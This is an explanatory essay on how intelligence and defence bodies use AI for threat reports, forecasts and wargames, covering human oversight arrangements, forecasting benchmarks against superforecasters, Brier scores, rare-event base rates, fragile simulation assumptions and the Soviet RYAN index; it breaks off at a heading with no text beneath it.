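# Human Oversight of AI Systems That Recommend Policy or Spending, and the Danger of Deferring to Machine Threat Forecasts

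## What AI-produced threat analysis is and who uses it

In AI-produced threat analysis, software generates all or part of an assessment of a hostile or harmful event, such as an invasion, a coup or a terrorist attack, and an official uses the assessment to set policy, commit forces or spend money. The output may be a written report, a ranked list of cases, a probability or the result of a simulated war. Intelligence services and defence ministries use this analysis, and private firms build much of the software.

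More is publicly known about the United States than about other countries. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a national security memorandum President Trump issued in June 2026 told the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster and work more closely with commercial suppliers. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, is setting up a mission centre for AI as part of a reorganisation due to finish in January 2027, and the CIA has rebuilt its technology and procurement offices. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, were already using AI in 2024.

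### From a question to a decision

In *AI and expertise*, an essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as an act of delegation. Decision-makers, meaning the officials, ministers, commanders and legislators who act on an analysis, cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles in person, so an intelligence service observes and interprets for them.

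Suppose a minister asks an intelligence service whether China will blockade Taiwan. Case officers recruit people with access to foreign decisions, satellites photograph ports and missile sites, and other staff intercept messages. An analyst weighs this material, much of it partial or contradictory, and reaches a judgement. The judgement often includes a threat forecast, a statement of how likely a hostile or harmful event is within a stated period, such as a 10 per cent chance of a blockade before the end of June. Colleagues review the analyst's report, and the minister reads it or hears a summary. The minister may then send ships, open talks, order more munitions or leave things as they are.

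A threat forecast can lead to spending long before any attack. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) lists resource allocation, deterrence and diplomacy among the main things that early warning makes possible. A wrong forecast can therefore cost a great deal of money even if no fighting follows.

When Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote in April 2025, people still did most threat analysis, and AI tools served only specialised purposes. They credited human analysis with two strengths: analysts can explain their assessments, and it is clear who is accountable for them. But people work more slowly and can handle less material. They also misread data, misjudge how reliable it is, or never learn that a useful source exists. The paper cites the warning signs that American agencies missed before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Any fair judgement of a machine's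 analysis has to compare it with the actual record of human analysts, including such failures.

### Where AI enters the chain

In threat analysis, AI now drafts and summarises text, sorts cases, forecasts events and simulates conflicts. These tasks differ widely in how many people use AI for them and in what the final reader sees.

Language models do the drafting. They are AI systems trained to produce text, such as the model behind ChatGPT, which can condense forty diplomatic cables into a page. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had for the first time used AI to generate an intelligence report. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) dates that report to 2025, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects. Semafor described the report as written with no human involvement.

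Ellis announced a plan for everyday work that sounds more modest. AI "coworkers" inside the CIA's analytic platforms will edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and help draft key judgments, the conclusions at the head of a report. Ellis said they "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that may be hard to ensure. Choosing between "likely" and "very likely" in a key judgment is a good part of the thinking, and an analyst who edits a sentence the model drafted starts from the model's choice. Ellis also expects CIA officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

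Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they present a false statement as fact. A summary might, for example, cite an intercepted phone call that never took place. If an account in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* is right, an "entirely false" AI-generated report almost started a war with China. Errors of this kind are hard to spot partly because a model's skill is so uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called the performance of leading systems "jagged" because they answered expert-level science questions yet stumbled over counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long task. A sophisticated paragraph is therefore weaker evidence that the simple facts in it are sound when a language model wrote it than when a person did.

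The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, in December 2025. Before then, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI of any kind. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million did so nearly every day, according to a senior official's figures that Harper reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026). Within days, Graham reported a higher number in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). The two figures conflict unless the officials counted different people or different dates, but both exceed half the workforce. Much of this use is office work, including the reports to legislators that Hale described in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026). User counts can't establish how many threat assessments a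 model has drafted, but the department plans to put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks, where such assessments circulate.

Sorting happens earlier, before anything is written. The software selects which cases a person should look at, and in what order. The largest current example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven combines sensor feeds and intelligence on one screen, where users identify targets, weigh responses and follow the results. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that advises the person who formally makes the decision. A simpler example would be a program that ranks shipping containers by risk for a customs officer, who chooses which to open.

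Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures measure the pace of the strikes, but judging how well Maven sorted targets would also require knowing how many it put forward, how many officers rejected, and how often the software and the officers were each right.

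Maven also matters for spending. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes its spread from intelligence operations into logistics, force readiness, budgeting data, and modelling and simulation. It also reports Stanley's remark that the Iran war had shown the need for a clearer view of munitions stocks. If one platform holds both the threat assessment and the inventory, an error in the assessment can lead to a mistaken purchase order without anyone writing a report in between.

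Forecasting tools assign a number or grade to the likelihood of future events. In late October 2026 the American firm Redpoint Advisors launched Rift, which uses a broad range of local data to rate the risk of conflict and protest in a given country, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026). Redpoint is a newcomer trying to establish itself in this market, so Rift shows what is on sale but not how many governments rely on such scores. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier examples, including Raven Sentry, a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and ViEWS, a research project that ran a competition between models of conflict in Africa. They see two uses for such tools in an intelligence service: continuous monitoring of the few countries that already worry it most, and some coverage of the many that its analysts have no time for.

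An April 2025 paper concluded that no AI system could yet predict geopolitical flashpoints consistently and with high accuracy. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that conclusion needs testing against newer models. One test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20 per cent chance, about one in five of them occurs. Calibration and the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, both describe a long run of forecasts, so a minister cannot judge either from a single forecast.

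Simulation is the role with the most ambitious plans and the least use so far. A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis in which people or models play the sides. Losey's *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the US Department of the Air Force, said on 30 November 2026 that AI would serve both the American side and the adversary in future games. A year earlier, the Air Force had asked industry for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a battle and respond on their own in real time, playing against one another, against people or alongside them. Niewood suggested building personas of individual commanders to add the confusion of war, which current games leave out.

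The examples are small for now. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, described a contest in which selected Marines and other personnel would face an AI-controlled adversary in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players control both sides in a long border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. Planners want more of this, and the Air Force's interest in China shows why. China has fought no major regional war in recent years that American analysts could observe, so a simulated Chinese command would fill a gap, but planners should be careful with it because they have little to check it against.

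### Three forms of human oversight

Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, correct or reject an AI system's output. It must guard against two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. For example, a watch officer might set aside a radio report of troops massing at the border because the screen shows no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. A ministry might drop a forecasting model after one embarrassing miss, even though the model has a better record than the ministry's own staff. A remedy for either mistake can make the other worse, since officials who learn to distrust every output will also reject the good ones.

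In the most familiar arrangement, a person approves each output before it has any effect. An analyst checks the AI-drafted judgment against the sources and signs it, or an officer confirms each target. Military writers call this having a human in the loop. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett (2026) says it provides legal clarity and control over escalation when a decision commits a country to something. But approving each output is slow. At the pace of the Iran campaign, one officer working day and night would have had about four minutes for each target. A real headquarters shares the work among many people, but the calculation shows why commanders look for something faster.

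In a second arrangement, called "human on the loop", the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and intervenes when something looks wrong. For example, a duty officer might watch a system that tracks troop movements around the clock and cancel an alarm set off by a known exercise. This keeps the machine's speed, but it protects much better against false alarms than against missed attacks, because the officer gets no alert to review when the software fails to flag an attack.

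People can also oversee a system from further away, by setting the rules in advance and reviewing the results afterwards. A foreign ministry could decide that any country above a certain risk score gets a full human assessment, and then compare a year's scores with what happened. The nearest equivalent in Annett is the human "near the loop", who keeps a continuous influence over framing, thresholds and intent, though that idea does not include the later audit. Such reviews can uncover faults that no single case would reveal, such as events rated 20 per cent likely happening half the time, but only after officials have acted on the forecasts.

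Annett would have commanders move between these arrangements as speed and danger change, and argues that concentrating authority at one point works less well than spreading influence over the whole life of a decision. The design is sensible, but it assumes that a person with the power to object will know when to use it. The first of three questions that any government using these analyses must answer is whether its decision-makers can evaluate them. In a study commissioned by Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, the Alan Turing Institute concluded that AI can add to the uncertainty already present in intelligence work, and called for training that would reach as high as ministers. The British government summarised the study in *AI will be key to future national security decision making* (2024).

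Another question is how overconfident output gains authority. A model's guess can become a sentence in a draft, then a key judgment, then a line in a minister's briefing, and each person who passes it on has some reason to assume the previous person checked it. The third question is who must check it: the analyst who signs, the agency that bought the tool, the company that built it, or an outside inspector or legislature.

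## How machine threat forecasts are made and how accurate they are

A forecast that gives a 10 per cent chance of a blockade of Taiwan before the end of June may come from a language model that searched the news and wrote out an argument, or from a statistical model that used no text about Taiwan. A minister can't tell which from the number alone. The two kinds of model make different kinds of errors, and most of the recent testing concerns language models.

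### From a question to a probability

A language-model forecaster is usually a commercial model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a "scaffold". Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a scaffold as a program that uses prompts and tools to guide the model through a long research process.

Forecasting begins with the wording of the question. "Will China blockade Taiwan?" is too vague to score, because a coast guard inspecting three cargo ships might or might not count as a blockade. Someone has to set a deadline, define "blockade" and name the source they will use to judge whether one occurred.

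The scaffold then gathers evidence. Cassi, a system from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters out old or irrelevant results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For the blockade, it might search separately for naval exercises, shipping insurance rates and coast guard notices. Another system, GreeneiBot2, runs several news and search services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question.

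Next, the model writes out its reasoning. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for automated forecasters, or bots, publishes the instructions it gives its own bots. Before giving a probability, a bot must state how much time remains, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world changes slowly most of the time. This advice is sound for most questions, but it lowers the forecast for events that break with the status quo, such as surprise attacks, where a warning would matter most.

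A model can give different answers to the same question, so most systems run it several times, or run several models, and combine the results. Suppose five runs put the chance of a blockade at 4, 6, 7, 9 and 30 per cent. The median is 7 per cent and the mean is about 11. The run that produced 30 per cent may have misread a headline, or it may have been the only one to find the crucial report. Cassi therefore has another language model analyse the reasoning behind the separate forecasts before it produces a final one.

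Some builders also adjust the final number. If events that a system rated at 90 per cent have happened only 75 per cent of the time, they can lower its future forecasts. They may also keep forecasts within limits, such as 2 and 98 per cent, to reduce the damage from one confident mistake. Such limits do little harm on questions about elections, but if a threat's true probability is one in 1,000, a minimum of 2 per cent overstates it twentyfold.

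Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo developed ViEWS, which produces monthly estimates of deaths from armed conflict in each country up to three years ahead. Its models learn from decades of records how past fighting, population, income and political institutions relate to later violence. Because ViEWS forecasts the same quantity every month, its record builds up quickly, and anyone can compare its forecasts with the eventual death counts. ViEWS does not take questions in words and cannot forecast a blockade of a kind that has never occurred, whereas a language model will answer almost any question, including those on which it has no record.

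### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose an analyst gives each of ten possible coups a 90 per cent chance, and six take place. Each of the six adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the other four adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The total is 3.30, so the average score is 0.33. Forecasts of 60 per cent would have added 0.16 for each of the six coups and 0.36 for each of the other four, for a score of 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the analyst did worse than someone who answered 50 per cent every time, who would have scored 0.25, even though most of the predicted coups took place.

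Statisticians split the score into three parts: a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, plus the uncertainty in the events. For the ten forecasts of 90 per cent, the parts are 0.09, 0 and 0.24. For ten forecasts of 60 per cent, they are 0, 0 and 0.24. The 60 per cent forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they would not help a foreign ministry decide which of the ten embassies to evacuate, because they give every embassy the same probability.

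A score should therefore be compared with a baseline, and the natural choice is the base rate, meaning how often such events happen overall. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search or background information. On the later questions, always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. Four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a real but small improvement. Newer models with search should do better. The geopolitics results illustrate the risk of relying on small samples. On the same 34 questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored an excellent 0.102 and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored a poor 0.229.

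### Comparisons with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, tests AI systems on yes-or-no questions about future events. It compares them with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Software generates half of each round's 500 questions from public data series. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives an example based on the conflict database ACLED, which was whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where the crowd's forecast or the betting price serves as a probability. One of these was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between June and September 2025.

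In October 2025 the superforecasters led with a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems had likely drawn level, with Cassi at the top. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one between them about 41 per cent of the time. The equivalent figures for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14 to 16 per cent. These figures don't prove equality, because a real gap is hard to detect in noisy data. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

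The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, on questions that none of the newest systems answered, so the institute compares the two using a statistical extrapolation that it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the comparison on this ground and adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to governments and companies, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair because a ministry choosing between a machine and a practised team learns little from how well people forecast separately. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

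Metaculus ran a more recent comparison of bots and professional forecasters in its spring 2026 tournament. There, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that resolved between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them. The organisers picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions would not affect the selection. They then combined the forecasts within each team and compared the two teams.

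Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that professional forecasters beat bots by 1.25 points a question, down from about 20 points a year earlier. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so the result is consistent with a small advantage for either side. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

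That edge has since shrunk. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the human team led the summer round by 0.26 points, far too little to distinguish from zero, and that only four professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that people led "by a large margin", but these two rounds have made that argument out of date.

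Open contests support the same conclusion. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judges them close to top human performance. When he wrote it in August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting firm, but the leaderboard is public. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on public questions that resolve within months and have a clear answer.

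### Help from market prices

Some of the AI models' accuracy on ForecastBench may come from other forecasters' predictions. For each question taken from a market or forecasting platform, entrants in the main tournament receive the market price or crowd forecast from about ten days before their answers are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

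*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because a few entries would seem to beat the market by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The test was a little harsh because ForecastBench's scoring uses the price on the day forecasts are due, which is newer and slightly more accurate than the one entrants receive. Against the older price, three-quarters of the leaderboard still did no better than an entrant who copied it.

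Dominus also examined the institute's own baseline models, which answer the same questions with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. These models had no access to news, so a full system would do better without the price than they did. The gap still matters to an intelligence service, because no public market sets a price on whether a foreign laboratory has restarted a secret weapons programme. A service that buys a forecaster for such questions needs to know its record on questions without a market price.

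A Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, summarised by Good Judgment, found that an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's written rationales listed market trackers as a main input. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100 per cent and the market put it in the low 90s, while the AI's forecast dipped below 90. One correct call can't establish who is better calibrated, and a forecaster who often says 100 per cent will eventually be wrong. But a founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting exchange Kalshi, which suggests a large advantage over prices in at least some markets.

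### A test during the Iran war

Most benchmark questions are unlike those that arise in a war. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) came closer by testing models on the opening days of the 2026 war with Iran. The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave the models only news published before each one, a pool that grew from 158 articles to 1,787. They then asked for a probability on each of 42 questions with checkable outcomes, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The war began after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes.

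On 27 February, the day before the American and Israeli strikes, the models generally treated an attack as imminent, citing the size of the American deployment and the credibility Washington would lose by withdrawing. A separate question asked whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave diplomacy a higher probability, citing reported progress at talks in Geneva, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed closer to its first answer. The researchers posed each question independently, so a model's answers could conflict. An official who had asked only about diplomacy would have received a less alarming forecast from the same model on the same evidence. Asking the question both ways takes little effort and would have exposed the conflict.

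Once the fighting started, several models did not assume that Iran would repeat its restrained response to the June 2025 strikes. They also gave little weight to Iranian threats of unlimited war and predicted retaliation aimed mainly at military targets. Li and colleagues judged the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors. Early answers tended to predict rapid containment, while later ones shifted towards a longer war of attrition. Officials who relied on the early answers when ordering munitions in the first week could have ordered too few.

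The researchers warn against reading the study as a benchmark, partly because some events that had not occurred when they wrote could still occur later. The choice of case is a greater limitation because every question comes from a crisis that became a war. The researchers also chose the turning points afterwards, partly from what five people in the region remembered most vividly. A model that predicted escalation in every crisis would appear accurate on such a test. Measuring its false alarms would require equal work on crises that did not lead to war.

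### Why rare threats are harder

False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a real attack, where a case might be one week's watch on one stretch of border. A warning system catches 90 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other cases. Over 100,000 cases, the results look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
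| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No attack | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 alarms, 90 are right, or about 1.8 per cent. Readers of a briefing that describes the system as "90 per cent accurate" may take an alarm as near-certain. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. An alarm is still informative, since an attack is almost eighteen times as likely when there is one (1.8 per cent, up from 0.1 per cent). That may well justify sending a drone to look, but whether it justifies a larger response depends on how much harm acting on a wrong probability would do.

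The Brier score is a poor measure of forecasting skill when attacks are this rare. A forecaster who gives every case a 0.1 per cent chance scores about 0.00100. One who uses the warning system perfectly, giving 1.8 per cent after an alarm and 0.01 per cent otherwise, scores about 0.00098. The second forecaster flags nine attacks in ten and the first flags none, yet their scores differ by less than 2 per cent. Averaging these scores with those from hundreds of ordinary questions will hide the difference.

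No one can collect enough outcomes to check such forecasts directly. If the official estimate were one attack in 1,000 cases and the true risk were three in 1,000, a run of 1,000 cases would still pass without an attack about one time in 20, so a quiet record can't rule out the higher risk. For invasions or nuclear use, even 1,000 comparable cases do not exist. Researchers usually test forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to forecast long-term dangers including nuclear war and pandemics. Its follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, measured their accuracy on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Skill on those questions may extend to forecasting the catastrophes themselves, but the scores can't establish that it does.

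Because outcomes are scarce, researchers may turn to backtests, in which they ask a model to forecast events that have already happened. The answers can reach the model through its training data or through a search that returns an article written after the event, and telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not reliably work. Researchers therefore use events from after the end of the training data, but this precaution is easy to get wrong. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* counts questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards as unseen, but lists training data up to January 2026 for one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that model may have seen some of the answers in training. The study's best score went to a model whose training data ended in March 2025, so leakage can't explain that result. ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking only about future events, but researchers must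 then wait for the outcomes, which may take decades for rare threats.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment makes the broader objection that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing (quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). That goes too far, because some models readily set aside the June 2025 precedent in the Iran study. But humans and machines both forecast poorly when conditions change fast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. One miss proves little, since events rated at 5 per cent should happen one time in 20, but repeated misses in the same direction point to a bias. Forecasters could show a similar bias when an adversary is rearming quickly or adopting new weapons, and the adversary,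 unlike the subject of most benchmark questions, may be trying to mislead them.

A threat forecast can also change the event it predicts. Suppose a service correctly gives each of ten planned attacks a 60 per cent chance of happening if governments do nothing. If governments ignored the warnings, six attacks would follow on average, and the forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. If governments reinforced their borders and only three attacks took place, the same forecasts would score 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. The service would seem to have exaggerated the threat because its warnings helped prevent attacks. A warning can also make a poor forecast look accurate if it prompts a mobilisation that frightens the other side into striking first.

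A more useful forecast would give one probability if the government sends ships and another if it doesn't. AI systems will produce both numbers on request, but Alexander's November 2026 article reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The specialists he consulted expected this ability to improve gradually. They would not guess whether it was better or worse than the average smart person's, but they thought it still fell short of top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead, because governments tend to send ships when an attack already looks likely, so ships and attacks will be correlated whether or not the ships deter anyone. To separate cause from correlation, the institute is testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers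 can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Researchers can't rerun real crises that way, which is part of the appeal of wargames.

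## How simulations and wargames produce confident answers

A planning staff can run the same simulated war ten thousand times overnight and put a single percentage in the morning briefing. Every run uses the same assumptions, though the percentage may look as if it came from ten thousand independent wars.

### Inside a simulation

Suppose a defence ministry wants to know whether an enemy could land an army on an island. Its analysts begin with a scenario in which twenty transport ships cross a strait in good weather. They assume that each ship has a 50 per cent chance of getting past the defenders' missiles and that the enemy commander will press on whatever the losses. Under the simulation's rules, the computer tosses a coin for each ship, and the invasion succeeds if at least 12 ships arrive. Because the tosses vary, the analysts run the simulation many times and report the share of invasions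 that succeed, which is about 25 per cent.

More runs make that figure more precise. The 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/N)

where q is the share of successful invasions and N is the number of runs. With 100 runs the margin is 8.5 percentage points either way, with 10,000 it is 0.85, and with a million it is less than 0.1. A ministry that pays for a million runs can report a 25.2 per cent chance of a successful invasion, correct to a tenth of a point.

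That precision is only as good as the 50 per cent that the analysts assumed for each ship. Other values give very different answers:

| Chance that each ship gets through | Chance that the invasion succeeds |
|---:|---:|
| 40% | 6% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 89% |

If the missiles are a little less effective than the analysts believed and 60 per cent of ships get through, the ministry's figure is 34 points too low. Running the simulation a million times instead of a hundred does not reduce that error, but it makes the figure look far more trustworthy.

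The rules can mislead even when the assumed numbers are right. Tossing a separate coin for each ship lets good and bad luck cancel out across the fleet, but in a real invasion the same event can help or hurt many ships at once. Suppose the defenders' radar works half the time, and each ship has a 30 per cent chance of getting through when it works and a 70 per cent chance when it fails. Each ship's average chance is still 50 per cent, but the invasion now succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. The original simulation can't show this effect because it doesn't include radar.

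The analysts could better use their computer time by varying the assumption. They would then tell the minister that the invasion's chance of success ranges from 6 per cent, if 40 per cent of ships get past the missiles, to 60 per cent, if 60 per cent do. This answer is less satisfying, but the minister would learn from it that the next thing to find out is how many ships are likely to get through.

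### The base of sand

Specialists complained about untested assumptions long before language models existed. In 1975 John Stockfisch, writing for the research institute RAND, called for a major shift of talent from building combat models to gathering evidence, as the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) recounts. In 1980 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the scientific understanding of conventional war "relatively primitive".

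In the best-known critique, *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) drew on a workshop of scientists and analysts who had all built and used military models. They called the Pentagon's approach "fatally flawed". The department was coming to depend more on simulations while spending little on evidence for their assumptions about combat. Some military organisations accepted a new model if it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster, a test the island simulation would pass just by running on a better computer.

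Officers learned wrong lessons from wargames and models built on wrong assumptions. Wargames in major exercises averaged the terrain over large hexagons on the map, so players "learned" that they could not cross some regions that a real army could. They also learned that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models underestimated the effect of surprise, speed and attacks from the flank. Davis and Blumenthal thought NATO had for years overestimated how quickly Soviet reserves could join an assault, partly because its models did not distinguish the training needed to attack from the training needed to defend. That mistake made the threat look larger, which would support the case for a larger budget.

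In 1989, when NATO was considering deep cuts in its forces, policymakers asked how few divisions could still hold the front. The answers ranged from 15 to 45. The presenters did not at first discuss the uncertainty or even acknowledge that the analyses disagreed, so a policymaker who heard only one briefing would have left with a firm number. In November 1990, the United States was considering an offensive to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but most analysts' models dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive.

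Davis and Blumenthal observe in a footnote that the raw ratio of forces bears no relation to who won historical battles. A pattern appears once analysts adjust for terrain, preparation, organisation and training, but they may not know those values before the fighting starts. A model can therefore explain past battles well and still predict the next one poorly.

Davis and Blumenthal wanted the Pentagon to keep using models, but to see them "less as answer machines" and more as a way to set out and explore what people know, including what they are unsure of. They even had doubts about the word "validation", which means testing whether a model represents the real world well enough for its intended use, because it suggests a certainty that isn't possible in the study of war. Five years later Hillestad, Bennett and Moore (1996), in *Modeling for Campaign Analysis*, were still recommending outside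 review of the models and better education for decision-makers about their limits. Computers have improved enormously since then, but the added speed mainly allows more runs and more detail, which weren't what the critics found missing.

### The KGB's index

One alarming historical case is RYAN, or VRYAN, a Soviet computer model named from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed it in the 1970s and reportedly told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. Most of what is public about RYAN comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the American President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in part in 2015.

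The model was meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that striking first might be justified. It held some 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The computer combined this information into an index of Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The programme's experts believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, and that 70 would give a desirable margin. According to the review, the model was soon producing "very unwelcome news".

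The index measured strength, but the KGB used it to warn about intentions, on the premise that the United States might be inclined to attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The KGB could update its figures for missiles and currency reserves every day without learning whether an American president wanted a war. It also could not check the safe level of 60 against experience, because no nuclear power had ever launched a surprise attack on another.

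KGB headquarters also gave its office in the United States extensive instructions to find evidence of an imminent attack, and the office had to set up a large RYAN unit to carry them out. Such an order could distort the reporting, because an officer who noticed lights burning late at a ministry would have something to send to Moscow, while an ordinary week would seem to offer nothing to report. If headquarters then counted the alarming reports, the total would depend partly on how hard it had pressed for them. In 1988 American analysts described RYAN as an effort to collect data and put it through a computer, which would have made such a total seem objective.

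It is harder to establish how much the model influenced Soviet leaders. In November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the Soviet side "highly dependent" on the model, but much of the board's evidence was second-hand. Soviet leaders also had reasons for fear apart from the model. By their calculations, new American missiles in Europe had cut the warning time for an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes.

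In a study published by the CIA, Fischer (1997) judged the fear closer to genuine than to propaganda. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, thinks it was both, and quotes critics who call research on the war scare "an echo chamber". RYAN is therefore good evidence that an index can make an assumption look like a measurement, but weaker evidence that such an index nearly caused a war.

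American analysts made the opposite mistake without a computer in two 1984 estimates, which declared that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the evidence could not support such certainty. It recommended that analysts write out each major interpretation and weigh both how likely it was to be right and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. An interpretation with a one-in-five chance of being right could then deserve most of a president's attention if wrongly rejecting it would do enough harm.

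### Language models as players

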